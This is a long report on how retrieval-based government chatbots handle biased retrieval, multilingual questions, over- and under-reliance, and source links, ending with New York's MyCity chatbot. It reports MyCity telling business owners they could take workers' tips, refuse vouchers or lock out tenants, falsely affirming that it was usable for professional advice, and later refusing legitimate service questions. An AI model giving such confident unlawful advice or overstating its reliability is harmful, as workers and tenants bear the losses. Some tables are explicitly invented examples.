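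Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models in September 2026, though on writing tasks such as drafting an email or editing a text. They took Chinese prompts written by real users and had a model translate them into English at set levels of skill, from very poor to excellent, in five aspects of writing. The replies rarely contained the prompts' spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to have the same poor organisation and narrow vocabulary.

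Prompts that scored lower also got worse replies. Scoring one level higher on a single aspect of the prompt, out of four levels, went with a reply rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The largest of these differences is about two-thirds of the 0.21-point gain from using a model ten times bigger. However, one of the aspects with the strongest effect was content, meaning how relevant and well developed the prompt's ideas were. A prompt that scores poorly on content gives the model less to work with in any language, so some of the difference isn't a penalty for weak English. A model also gave the quality scores, which agreed only moderately with those of two people.

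A chatbot has less room for this kind of copying when it answers a policy question than when it writes an email, because the answer has to state a rule from the passages. The likelier harm is an answer that leaves out a condition, which none of these three studies measured. An operator can limit the effect of labels by passing the model only the facts in the user's description that a rule uses, such as age or immigration status.

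### Changing one detail about the person

A tester can sometimes check for unequal treatment without knowing the correct answer, by adding or changing a detail about the person that shouldn't matter and checking that the output stays the same. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with 100 short texts that a model had to classify as positive, negative or neutral. They added each of 21 details about race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each text, one at a time, which gave 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. For each one, the program retrieved four online comments from a collection that people had labelled as toxic or not.

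The number of toxic comments among the four changed in 28.5% of the pairs. The final classification changed in 18% to 33% of them, depending on which of three small models produced it. Details about race accounted for nearly half of the changes, though that share depends partly on how many of the 21 details were about race.

A collection of online comments is close to the worst case, because hostile remarks about a group have embeddings similar to that of any mention of the group. Official guidance contains no such remarks. Adding any words to a short text also changes its embedding, so a careful version of the test would include irrelevant details unrelated to identity, such as the weather, and count only the changes beyond what those details cause.

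The law often treats people differently by age, nationality or disability, so the tester has to pick details that the particular rule ignores. Eastmark's notice period is the same for every tenant it covers, so "I'm a Nigerian nurse" and "I'm a retired teacher" should both get "three months". In a question about a state pension, however, changing the user's age should change the answer.

Retrieved documents can also make a chatbot's replies more prejudiced. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences, with and without retrieved web pages. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters agreed with 5.9% of the sentences without retrieval, 15.2% with keyword search and 25% with embedding search. The 70-billion version also agreed with 5.9% without retrieval, but only 3.3% with keyword search and 4.7% with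 embedding search. The result matters most to operators who run a small model on their own machines to save money or keep data in-house. Zhang and colleagues propose filtering out biased passages after the search or retraining the retriever to avoid them, and report that both methods make small models fairer without reducing their accuracy.

### When retrieval helps some questions more than others

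Retrieval can raise average accuracy and still widen the gap between topics. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, had two small models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. They scored each article from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched the real one, then compared groups of titles, such as popular and unpopular topics. Retrieval raised the average score for both models.

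On geography, however, retrieval widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity groups from 8.3 points to as much as 20.8 for Google's Gemma model, probably because a search finds more useful material on well-covered subjects. But retrieval cut one gap from 10.8 points to 1.6 when the task was to write a title for an article on military history.

These groups are subjects of questions, and the study had no users. But people ask about their own lives. If residents of small towns ask about small towns, and the collection holds little on those towns, a chatbot can improve on average while those residents fall further behind. An operator who adds retrieval should therefore compare the gains across subjects.

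### Re-ranking for balance

When a collection leans one way, a program can correct for it by choosing passages for balance as well as relevance. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that had two equally good answers, such as a liberal and a conservative view of animal farming, or a male and a female philosopher. It measured lean as the share of answers from one side minus the share from the other, so 0 is balanced and −1 means always liberal or always male.

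They first worked out how much each position in the list of passages sways a given model, by varying the passages and recording its choices. The results fitted a simple formula reasonably well for most models:

lean of the answers = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + L

Here E₁ is the average lean of the passages in first position, w₁ is how strongly that position sways the model, and L is the model's own lean. The program then adjusts each passage's relevance score according to its side and position, trying a range of adjustment strengths. It keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted lean is no more than 0.1 in either direction.

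| Model and question type, two passages | Lean before | Lean after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, political | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, political | −0.38 | +0.14 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, political | −0.15 | −0.16 | 1.00 |
| Llama, gender | −0.80 | +0.02 | 0.89 |

A relevance of 1 means the program kept the two most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 means it kept the two least relevant. Llama's gender score of −0.80 means it chose the man for 90 questions in 100. Without passages, it had chosen the man for about 54, so most of the imbalance came from a collection with far more biographies of men. Correcting this imbalance lowered relevance more than correcting Llama's political lean did, because the program had fewer biographies of women to choose from. For Qwen, the correction went too far, and the answers leaned the other way. Gemma, which refused a sixth of the political questions,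 barely changed.

Most policy questions have a right answer, so balance is the wrong aim for them. If a parent asks about the income limit for free childcare, replacing the passage that gives the limit with a less relevant one for balance can only do harm. Balancing the passages suits contested questions, such as whether Iceland should have resumed its talks with the EU, but someone must first label every passage by side, and public bodies find that kind of editorial judgement awkward.

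It also wouldn't remove the political effect Tang and colleagues found. The program balances the average over all questions, so people on the left could still receive mostly left-leaning passages, and people on the right mostly right-leaning ones, while the overall score stayed at 0.

### What is known about policy chatbots

The studies in this section used encyclopaedia facts, health advice, news, writing tasks and online comments. Most used open retrievers and models from 2025 or earlier. None measured how often a person claiming a benefit gets a wrong answer because of how they write.

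There is little direct evidence from public services, but it also suggests that wording affects the answer. In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, some questions went unanswered because of how they were phrased, but the Government Digital Service hasn't published how many or who asked them. The questions in Butler and Butler's criminal law test deliberately shared few words with the documents, and the choice of embedding model made a large difference. People without legal training also use few of the law's words, so that choice probably matters a great deal to them.

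An operator could measure the effect directly by recruiting people from the groups it is concerned about and asking them to put a set of test questions in their own words. Reusens and colleagues gathered their prompts in much the same way. The operator could then give the retriever and the model different versions of each question, to find out which step is responsible. These results are invented:

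| Version the retriever gets | Version the model gets | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 90% |
| User's own words | Plain | 82% |
| Plain | User's own words | 89% |
| User's own words | User's own words | 81% |

In this example, the search accounts for eight of the nine points lost. The fix would be to rewrite the question for the search only and still show the model the user's own words, since rewriting may drop details. Because every version covers the same questions, the comparison also needs fewer marked answers than one between separate groups of users.

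### Questions in another language

GOV.UK Chat's documents are all in English, so a tenant who asks in Polish depends on the system to match the question to English text. There are three ways to do this.

| Method | Cost | Main risk | Language of the linked page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the question into the documents' language, then the answer back | An extra model call or two per question | A mistranslated legal term sends the search to the wrong passage | The documents' |
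| Use an embedding model trained on many languages | One change of embedding model | Weaker matching in languages with little training text | The documents' |
| Translate the collection | Every passage, and again after every change | Translations that are wrong or out of date | The user's |

Translating the question is the easiest option to add to an existing chatbot, but legal vocabulary makes it error-prone. The Polish word *wypowiedzenie* covers giving notice but can come out in English as "termination", so a tenant's question about notice of a rent increase could match the passage on ending a tenancy. The Afrikaans test, where poor translation cut recall by about a fifth, gives a rough idea of the damage. That test used a round trip through an older translation program, so a single translation by a current model should lose much less. Having the program insert a glossary of official terms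 into the translation prompt would be an easy safeguard.

A multilingual embedding model avoids that step, because its makers train it to give a Polish sentence and its English equivalent similar numbers. Keyword search can't match text across languages, except for names, form numbers and sums of money. If the documents are in two languages, the retriever may also rank passages in the language of the question higher. For example, if a chatbot held both Welsh and English guidance, a Welsh question might bring up an outdated Welsh page ahead of the current English one.

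Only a translated collection gives users a source page in their own language. A translator who manages 2,500 words a day would need more than a century to translate GOV.UK Chat's roughly 70 million words into one other language. A model can do it far faster, but someone still has to check legal text. A sensible compromise is to have people translate the few hundred pages that speakers of a language ask about most, and to translate users' questions for everything else.

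None of the nine studies in this section used questions in one language to search documents in another, so they can't show which method works best for policy questions. Writing the answer is a separate problem. In Einarsson and colleagues' test, some web answers were in poor Icelandic.

### People who sign, speak or write little

British Sign Language has its own grammar and no widely used written form. For many deaf people who sign, written English is a second language, so they face the same difficulties as other second-language users when they type to a chatbot. They need signed video, not a written translation of the documents. An operator can record videos in advance for common questions but can't easily produce one for every possible reply. A chatbot could link to these videos where they exist and offer a video call with an interpreter for other questions.

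People who find typing hard can speak their questions instead, but speech recognition makes errors too. It usually replaces the misheard words with real ones, so "rent arrears" might become "rent a year's". A spelling checker won't flag this, and the retriever will search for passages about yearly rent. People with strong regional or foreign accents are likely to get more of these errors. Reading the question back to the user before searching would catch some of them but make the conversation longer.

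## How far people rely on the answers

The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on what the reader does with it. A tenant in Eastmark relies on the chatbot too much if they plan around its wrong answer of "two months", and too little if they doubt its correct answer of "three months" and pay the higher rent next month. Researchers call these over-reliance and under-reliance. Accuracy scores like those GOV.UK Chat publishes don't measure either one.

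### Caseworkers and deliberately wrong suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured both among caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They first built a set of 770 difficult multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of food stamps. The topics came from national data on mistakes that state agencies make in real cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and two professional food stamp auditors confirmed each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only elderly or disabled clients can.

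The experiment used only 89 of the 770 questions, partly because the team needed believable wrong suggestions for some of them. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers, with about four years' experience on average, each answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 worked without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

The team collected these suggestions from two OpenAI models in advance, and experts helped pick the most useful right one and the most plausible wrong one for each question. The team could then set how many of a caseworker's 45 suggestions were right, from 24 (53%) to all 45. The suggestions had no citations, and the team asked participants not to look anything up, so caseworkers could judge them only from their own knowledge.

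The control group answered 49% of questions correctly, compared with the 20–25% that guessing would give. Each of the other caseworkers got suggestions at one of ten accuracy levels: 53%, 60%, 67%, 73%, 80%, 87%, 93%, 96%, 98% or 100%. The seven lowest levels had only five to eight people each, so Gosciak and colleagues averaged the results in three bands. The third column is calculated from the number of people at each level.

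| Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

A straight line fitted to all the levels gives caseworkers an accuracy of about 52% with the worst chatbot, 67% with one that is right 80% of the time, and 78% with a perfect one. But the results by band suggest that caseworkers' gains shrink as the chatbot improves. From the lowest band to the middle one, the suggestions improved by 24 points and the caseworkers by 16. From the middle band to the top one, the suggestions improved by 11 points and the caseworkers by only 3.

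Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau" and estimate that it starts at around 80% chatbot accuracy. The exact point is uncertain because the middle band had only 17 people. It is clearer that caseworkers fell short even when all their suggestions were correct. On hard questions, they got only 65% right, though that was far above the control group's 22%.

### What a wrong suggestion costs

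At least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion on 35 of the questions. On these questions, the control group got 38% right. Caseworkers who saw a right suggestion got 73% right, and those who saw a wrong one got 18.5% right.

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which at least 75% of the control group could answer unaided. They cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so that estimate is rough.

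These figures show when a chatbot helps on balance. In a regression over all the questions, a right suggestion added about 6 points on easy ones and a wrong suggestion took away about 54. If a share a of the suggestions is right, the average effect in points is

6 × a − 54 × (1 − a)

On easier questions, the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy only if more than 90% of its suggestions are right. On hard questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 45 points. Caseworkers got only 22% of these questions right without help, so a wrong suggestion could lower accuracy by at most 22 points. The chatbot therefore helps on hard questions once about a third of its suggestions are right.

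Caseworkers therefore gain most if they consult a chatbot only on questions they can't answer themselves. The experiment showed a suggestion beside every question, so it may overstate the harm on easy questions in ordinary work, where people choose when to consult the chatbot.

Caseworkers were poor at telling good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between the perceived and actual accuracy of the suggestions was 0.04, or practically none. Caseworkers agreed with a bad chatbot about as often as with a good one. How often they had accepted earlier suggestions was a better predictor of whether they would accept a new one, which looks more like habit than judgement. Years of experience made no significant difference to their accuracy.

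Gosciak and colleagues conclude that people failing to use correct suggestions is a much larger problem than people following wrong ones. That holds in their experiment, where even the worst chatbot was right on 53% of questions. A caseworker who accepted every suggestion would therefore have beaten the control group's average at every level of chatbot accuracy.

But the questions were deliberately hard, and the participants didn't know whether their chatbot was right half the time or always. They also couldn't look anything up, so they had good reason to be cautious about its answers. A caseworker in an office could open the manual, and would do best to check the doubtful answers. Inattention may also explain some of the shortfall, since 37% of participants failed an attention check.

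Changing the client's age or gender made no significant difference to caseworkers' accuracy when neither affected the answer. Caseworkers were less accurate when the client's circumstances did change the answer. Each caseworker had four such questions. The control group got 51% of the other questions right but only 33% of these, and caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got 7% of these right.

### Nava's chatbot in real offices

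The experiment was modelled on a real chatbot built by Nava, an American company that develops software for public services. The chatbot searches a hand-picked set of official programme documents and shows quotations from them under each answer. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a "randomized controlled trial with 125 caseworkers". This is the same experiment, run by many of the same people, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence on accuracy.

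Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%, or about 20 percentage points on a base of 49%. This is an estimate because the caseworkers saw the prepared suggestions rather than Nava's live answers.

Nava's chatbot itself answered 85% of the 89 questions correctly with the multiple-choice options and 76% without them. Caseworkers type open questions, so 76% is the more realistic figure. On the straight line above, that corresponds to a caseworker accuracy of about 65%, a relative gain of about a third. The trial didn't test whether Nava's quotations help, because the suggestions didn't include any.

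Among the caseworkers who saw suggestions in the trial, experience was unrelated to accuracy. The trial therefore doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that tools like this help newer staff in particular. The gains differed most clearly between questions and were largest on the hardest ones. New staff may well find more questions hard, but the trial didn't show that they gained more.

Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was part of Benefit Navigator, a web tool that caseworkers use to help clients find benefits and tax credits. About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use fell over time. It was highest at sites where staff took part in training, managers kept encouraging them and colleagues helped each other. Sites that see clients briefly also used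 it more than those that manage cases over a long period.

Forty percent of respondents were enthusiastic about recommending the chatbot. The overall score, which is the enthusiastic share minus the unenthusiastic share, was 11, so about 29% were unenthusiastic.

Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives reasons why caseworkers stopped using the chatbot. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others already knew the answer, or preferred each programme's own website. The chatbot covered state and federal programmes but couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines. Caseworkers also worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted to see a "last updated" date on every answer.

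Declining use is therefore weak evidence that people rely on the chatbot too little. In the survey that accompanied the experiment, about half of the caseworkers said they had a question they couldn't answer a couple of times a month at most. For them, two prompts a month may be the right number. It is also reasonable to be reluctant to trust an undated answer when rules change often, and adding the date is an easy fix.

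The pilot produced little evidence about outcomes for clients. It suggested the chatbot might make caseworkers' jobs less taxing, but too few people completed the final survey to be sure.

### Adjudicators who wrote better questions anyway

A trial in Colorado found no clear gain from a different kind of tool. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. They worked with adjudicators, the state officials who decide claims for unemployment benefit.

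If a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both. The tool suggests topics and then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. It runs on small models from Meta, which the researchers trained on past claims and kept inside the state's computer system to protect claimants' data.

Eight adjudicators worked through past claims from people who had quit their jobs, using the tool in alternate weeks. They produced 788 sets of questions. Six members of the state's quality assurance team then compared pairs of sets for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

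The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. Reviewers had no significant preference between questions written with the tool and without it. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, though only half thought it saved them time.

The trial also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had actually sent at the time in 54% of 90 comparisons, and preferred the old questions in 31%. They also preferred what adjudicators wrote without help during the trial to the old questions, by 56% to 26%. An agency that looked only at the first result might have bought the tool. The adjudicators weren't chosen at random and had no backlog to hurry them, and they may have taken more care because researchers were watching. They had less room to improve than adjudicators have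 on an ordinary day.

Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with its help, and the gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. The researchers suggest the tool could make treatment of claimants more consistent, though two people are too few to establish this. Greater consistency would matter a great deal to people whose result now depends on who handles the claim.

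Magesh and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance or under-reliance in Colorado. Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged 22% of the time, discarded it 1% of the time, and improved it when they edited it. The Los Angeles caseworkers did much worse at separating good suggestions from bad, probably because their task was different. An adjudicator who has just read a claim can see whether a draft question is relevant to it, but a caseworker can't tell whether a stated income rule is right without already knowing the rule.

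The users also differed, as Colorado's adjudicators specialise in one programme, while the Los Angeles caseworkers may cover a dozen. The Colorado trial included no deliberately wrong suggestions, so it can't show what adjudicators do when the tool is badly mistaken. Policy chatbots answer questions about rules, so the Los Angeles experiment is the closer comparison.

### Applicants without a caseworker

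Members of the public usually know less about the rules than either group. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had been rejected for food stamps at least once. Each tried a chatbot the researchers had set up with GPT-4o and a state policy manual. The chatbot's instructions included warnings about possible errors, and the interviewers stressed the risk too.

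Five of the ten participants accepted what the chatbot told them without wanting to check it. Others said they would look for the official website or phone the benefits office. One participant liked the chatbot because it avoided an hour on hold, but would have phoned the office to double-check its answers, which would bring back the wait.

Ten people are too few to give a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of people who don't check could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. They were also recruited on Reddit, nine of the ten had a degree, and they rated their own digital skills highly, so the typical applicant may find checking harder. The interviews also covered only what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when rent is due.

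Trust in an institution can carry over to its chatbot. After its first experiment, the Government Digital Service (2024) reported that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. In later testing, some users thought that answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, or that only their own badly worded questions could cause a mistake (Government Digital Service, 2024). Others expected to spot any error themselves, but the Los Angeles results suggest that even professionals are often wrong to expect this.

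Opinions about these chatbots are more common than data on results for claimants. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a test by Propel, whose app shows more than 5 million Americans their food stamp balance each month. In spring 2025, Propel offered an AI chat to people whose expected payment hadn't arrived, usually because of a paperwork problem. Some people in this situation reapply from scratch, which restarts a 30-day process, when sending in a missing payslip or signing a form might be enough.

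Just over half of those offered help used it, and the chat assisted about 1,000 people. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, users got their next payment sooner, and more of them had their benefits restored within the month. Guarino, who works for Propel, calls the gains modest and gives no figures. Still, payments are a better measure than satisfaction because they reflect both the chatbot's mistakes and any good advice that users ignored.

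### Do links make errors harmless?

How well source links protect users from a chatbot's errors depends on whether people open them and what they find there. Operators often respond to concerns about errors by arguing that a careful user can catch any mistake if every answer links to its source.

There is little evidence from public services on how often people check a chatbot's answers against the source. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, the Government Digital Service found that users expected warnings about accuracy and appreciated being able to double-check answers at source. It analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot but hasn't published how often people opened a link, and people may find links reassuring without ever clicking them.

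*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people saw chatbot answers to general questions, each with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A citation can therefore add to misplaced trust among people who don't check it.

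Opening the page doesn't catch every error either.

| What is wrong with the answer | What the reader finds on the linked page |
|---|---|
| The chatbot invented a closing date | No closing date, though the reader may assume it is on another page |
| It left out the care home exception to the Winter Heating Supplement | The exception, if the reader gets to the end |
| It treated a salary as "adjusted net income" | The same term, without its definition |
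| It gave Eastmark's old notice period | The old rule, which confirms the answer |
| It gave Westmark's notice period | Westmark's rule, which confirms the answer |

In the last two cases, a tenant who follows the advice to check becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Only a tenant who notices the date or the name of the province, which the chatbot missed, will catch the error.

Checking also takes time, about four minutes to read a page of 1,000 words. If one answer in ten is inaccurate, a user who reads every linked page in full spends about 40 minutes for each inaccurate answer. It is reasonable not to check an answer about office opening hours, but users can't easily tell which of their questions are risky.

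The source can be harder to read than the answer. Nava's chatbot wrote at the level of the last three years of American high school, above the recommended level of about age 13 or 14, but its source policy manuals required college-level reading. GOV.UK's guidance is written for the public, so the gap there is probably smaller. Language can also prevent people from reading the source at all. One Propel user switched to Haitian Creole mid-conversation and the chatbot did too, but a link to a page in English would have been little use to someone who reads only Creole.

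The share of wrong answers that a link catches is roughly

share caught = o × f × n

where o is the chance that the user opens the page, f the chance that they find the relevant rule, and n the chance that they notice it conflicts with the answer. In this example, with invented values, 10 of every 100 answers are wrong.

| User | o | f | n | Share caught | Wrong answers left per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
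| Caseworker | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49% | 5.1 |
| Claimant who reads official English easily | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 22% | 7.8 |
| Claimant who reads little English | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% | 9.6 |

Without links, each of the three would be left with 10 wrong answers. Links help all of them, but correct twelve times as many wrong answers for the caseworker as for the claimant who reads little English. Operators who rely on links to correct mistakes therefore give the most protection to the people who need the chatbot least. This comparison does not measure how much a remaining error harms each person.

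### Designs that might reduce misplaced trust

Warnings are the most common safeguard. GOV.UK Chat's introductory screens used to explain hallucination, but the team has since cut them to three messages, one of which encourages users to double-check answers. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and that warnings can make people trust accurate information less. In Los Angeles, where caseworkers already ignored many correct suggestions, a general warning might have lowered their scores.

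Warnings on particular answers look more promising. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people answers to medical questions from an imaginary AI search engine. When some answers began with a phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. The benefit depends on the phrase appearing mostly on doubtful answers, so a policy chatbot would need reliable estimates of how likely each of its answers is to be wrong.

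Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked the most effective versions least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Caseworkers could give their own decision first because they often already have a view, but someone asking about a benefit for the first time has no decision to give.

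Nava makes its chatbot's answers easier to check. The model writes a summary and identifies the paragraphs it used, and an ordinary program copies those paragraphs from the source. The model therefore can't invent quotations, and the reader doesn't have to search a manual for the rule. Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* reports encouraging feedback, including from a caseworker who trusted the chatbot more than Google. This feedback shows that the design increases trust, but not that it helps people reject wrong answers. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy.

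Two other suggestions are to tell users how accurate the chatbot is overall, or not to use it for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible. Neither has been tested yet. Knowing the overall accuracy might persuade caseworkers to use more of a good chatbot's suggestions, but they couldn't tell from it which answers are wrong.

People who can't check an answer may be better served by a safeguard that doesn't require them to. Propel kept its test small enough for its staff to take over, and they contacted users directly when the chatbot detected that it couldn't help. But this handover depends on the chatbot recognising that it can't help, so a fluent wrong answer would not trigger it.

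## Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

When a user acts on a wrong answer, the person harmed often never saw the conversation. New York City's MyCity chatbot is the best-documented example because journalists, lawyers and auditors all tested it while the public was using it.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an online portal for city services. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was meant to answer business owners' questions using more than 2,000 pages of the city's business website.

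The nonprofit newsroom The Markup tested New York City's chatbot and reported the results in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, first published on 29 March 2024. The chatbot told staff that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which city law forbids except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives. It also told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that restaurants could refuse cash. Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, then tested the chatbot. It told her that locking out a tenant was legal and that there was no limit on the rent a landlord could charge.

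The chatbot's answers were inconsistent. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question and all got the wrong one. Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the chatbot was still online days later, telling users that employers could fire workers who refuse to cut their dreadlocks. It also told them that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten, as long as it informed customers.

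The city kept the chatbot running and strengthened the warning. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* describes the new text, which called the chatbot a beta product and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it replied "yes". The warning was on the web page but apparently not in the chatbot's prompt.

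The NYC Department of Small Business Services' *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of prompt changes to the city's chatbot in April 2024, a switch to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in May and then to GPT-4o in June. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. The notice left in its place directs visitors to the city's main website but doesn't correct any of the old answers.

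### Missing rules and misread ones

Neither the city nor Microsoft explained the errors when Reuters asked (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*). Outsiders can still infer some of the causes from the answers.

| Question | What the chatbot did | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take a cut of my workers' tips? | Cited a city page on reporting tips, summarised it correctly, then concluded that employers may take a share | The page doesn't cover the question, and the model drew a false conclusion from it |
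| Can my business refuse cash? | Replied that no city rule requires businesses to accept it, though the council passed one in 2020 | Probably a missing passage, with its absence treated as permission |
| Is there a limit on rent? | Replied that there is none | Probably a coverage gap, since the collection consisted of business pages |
| What is the minimum wage? | Gave $15 after it had risen to $16 | An outdated page or the model's training |
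| Must landlords accept vouchers? | Answered wrongly for The Markup's ten staff and correctly for the news site Quartz | Unclear |
| How do I dispose of business waste? | Declined, then gave a detailed answer when asked again | The search or the question filter, since the text was probably there |

The answer about tips comes closest to a misreading of the source. Wilkins, in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, quotes the chatbot's reasoning, which turns a duty to report tips into a right to take them. But Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) notes that the linked page doesn't cover whether employers may take tips. The rule against it is in state labour law. The model therefore had a passage on the right subject that lacked the rule, and it should have declined to answer. Checking each claim against the passage could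 have caught the error, because nothing on the page supports the conclusion.

The voucher answer is harder to diagnose. According to Quartz, the city's website states the rule, but the chatbot's collection may have lacked that page. The correct answers could have come from a passage the search found only sometimes, or from the model's training.

Changing the model, as the city did in 2024, can reduce false conclusions like the one about tips, but it can't supply a missing law. By 2025 the recorded failures were mostly refusals. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) cites a weekly report in which city staff listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. It had failed on 23 about government services, including five about childcare. The Markup also noticed that the city seemed to have narrowed what the chatbot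 would answer. This probably made it safer for workers and tenants, but less useful to the owners it was built for.

### The city's defence

Adams argued that the only way to fix the technology's problems was to put it into real use. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes in its early days and got better. The city's technology office said the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers and had disclosed its risks. A year later the city's chief technology officer was still defending the gradual development of MyCity and planning to expand the chatbot, according to City & State (2025).

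The MapQuest comparison leaves out who is harmed by the mistakes. A driver with a bad map gets lost and soon finds out. When an employer follows a chatbot's bad advice, the harm can fall on a waiter, who may never learn where the advice came from.

In its reply to the Comptroller's auditors, the city also defended the chatbot, claiming over 95% accuracy, almost no hallucinations and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The auditors recalculated the accuracy for August 2025 as a share of all questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%, depending on the week. The city's accuracy figure also left out responses that its staff had marked as having "room for improvement".

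The city and the auditors based their feedback figures on nearly the same data. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and voted on 70 of the answers. Fifty of those votes were negative, which is 71% of the votes but only 2.3% of the questions. The city's percentage is based on all questions, so it treats everyone who didn't vote as satisfied. The auditors' is based only on votes and may overstate the problem, because annoyed users are more likely to vote. With votes on only 3% of questions, neither figure shows how many users got a bad answer.

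The auditors recommended structured testing to find flaws. The city disagreed, saying it already did such testing, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

### Who pays

Suppose a restaurant owner asks the chatbot whether employers can take a share of their workers' tips. It answers "yes", and the owner starts taking a tenth of the tips of five waiters. If each waiter earns $500 a week in tips, the owner takes $250 a week from them, or $6,500 over six months.

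If the waiters never complain, they bear the whole loss. If they sue, New York law lets them recover the $6,500 with interest, plus up to another $6,500 in damages. The owner can avoid the extra damages by proving a good-faith belief that the deduction was legal, and a saved copy of the chatbot's answer might help. The owner would still have to repay the tips and probably pay the waiters' legal fees. The city would almost certainly pay nothing. New York's highest court held in *McLean v. City of New York* (2009) that the city isn't liable for careless official acts unless it owed the injured person a special duty, beyond its duty to the public.

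The loss therefore falls on the waiters or the owner, depending on whether the waiters know their rights. Low-paid workers who are new to the country are probably the least likely to make a claim. A tenant with a housing voucher has even less chance of a remedy, because a landlord who follows the chatbot's advice doesn't reply to the application.

This kind of harm also rarely shows up in complaints. The Department of Small Business Services recorded only 16 questions or complaints about the whole MyCity business site in 2024, the year the errors made national news. A department that judged the chatbot by complaints would have concluded it was working well.

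### Simplified guidance and people without advisers

Official guidance can cost people money even when staff have checked every word. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) surveyed the automated guidance of US federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States. They analysed the most developed tools and held ten interviews with officials in 2021. These tools predated today's chatbots, and staff had written or approved every answer, so some officials believed the tools couldn't be wrong.

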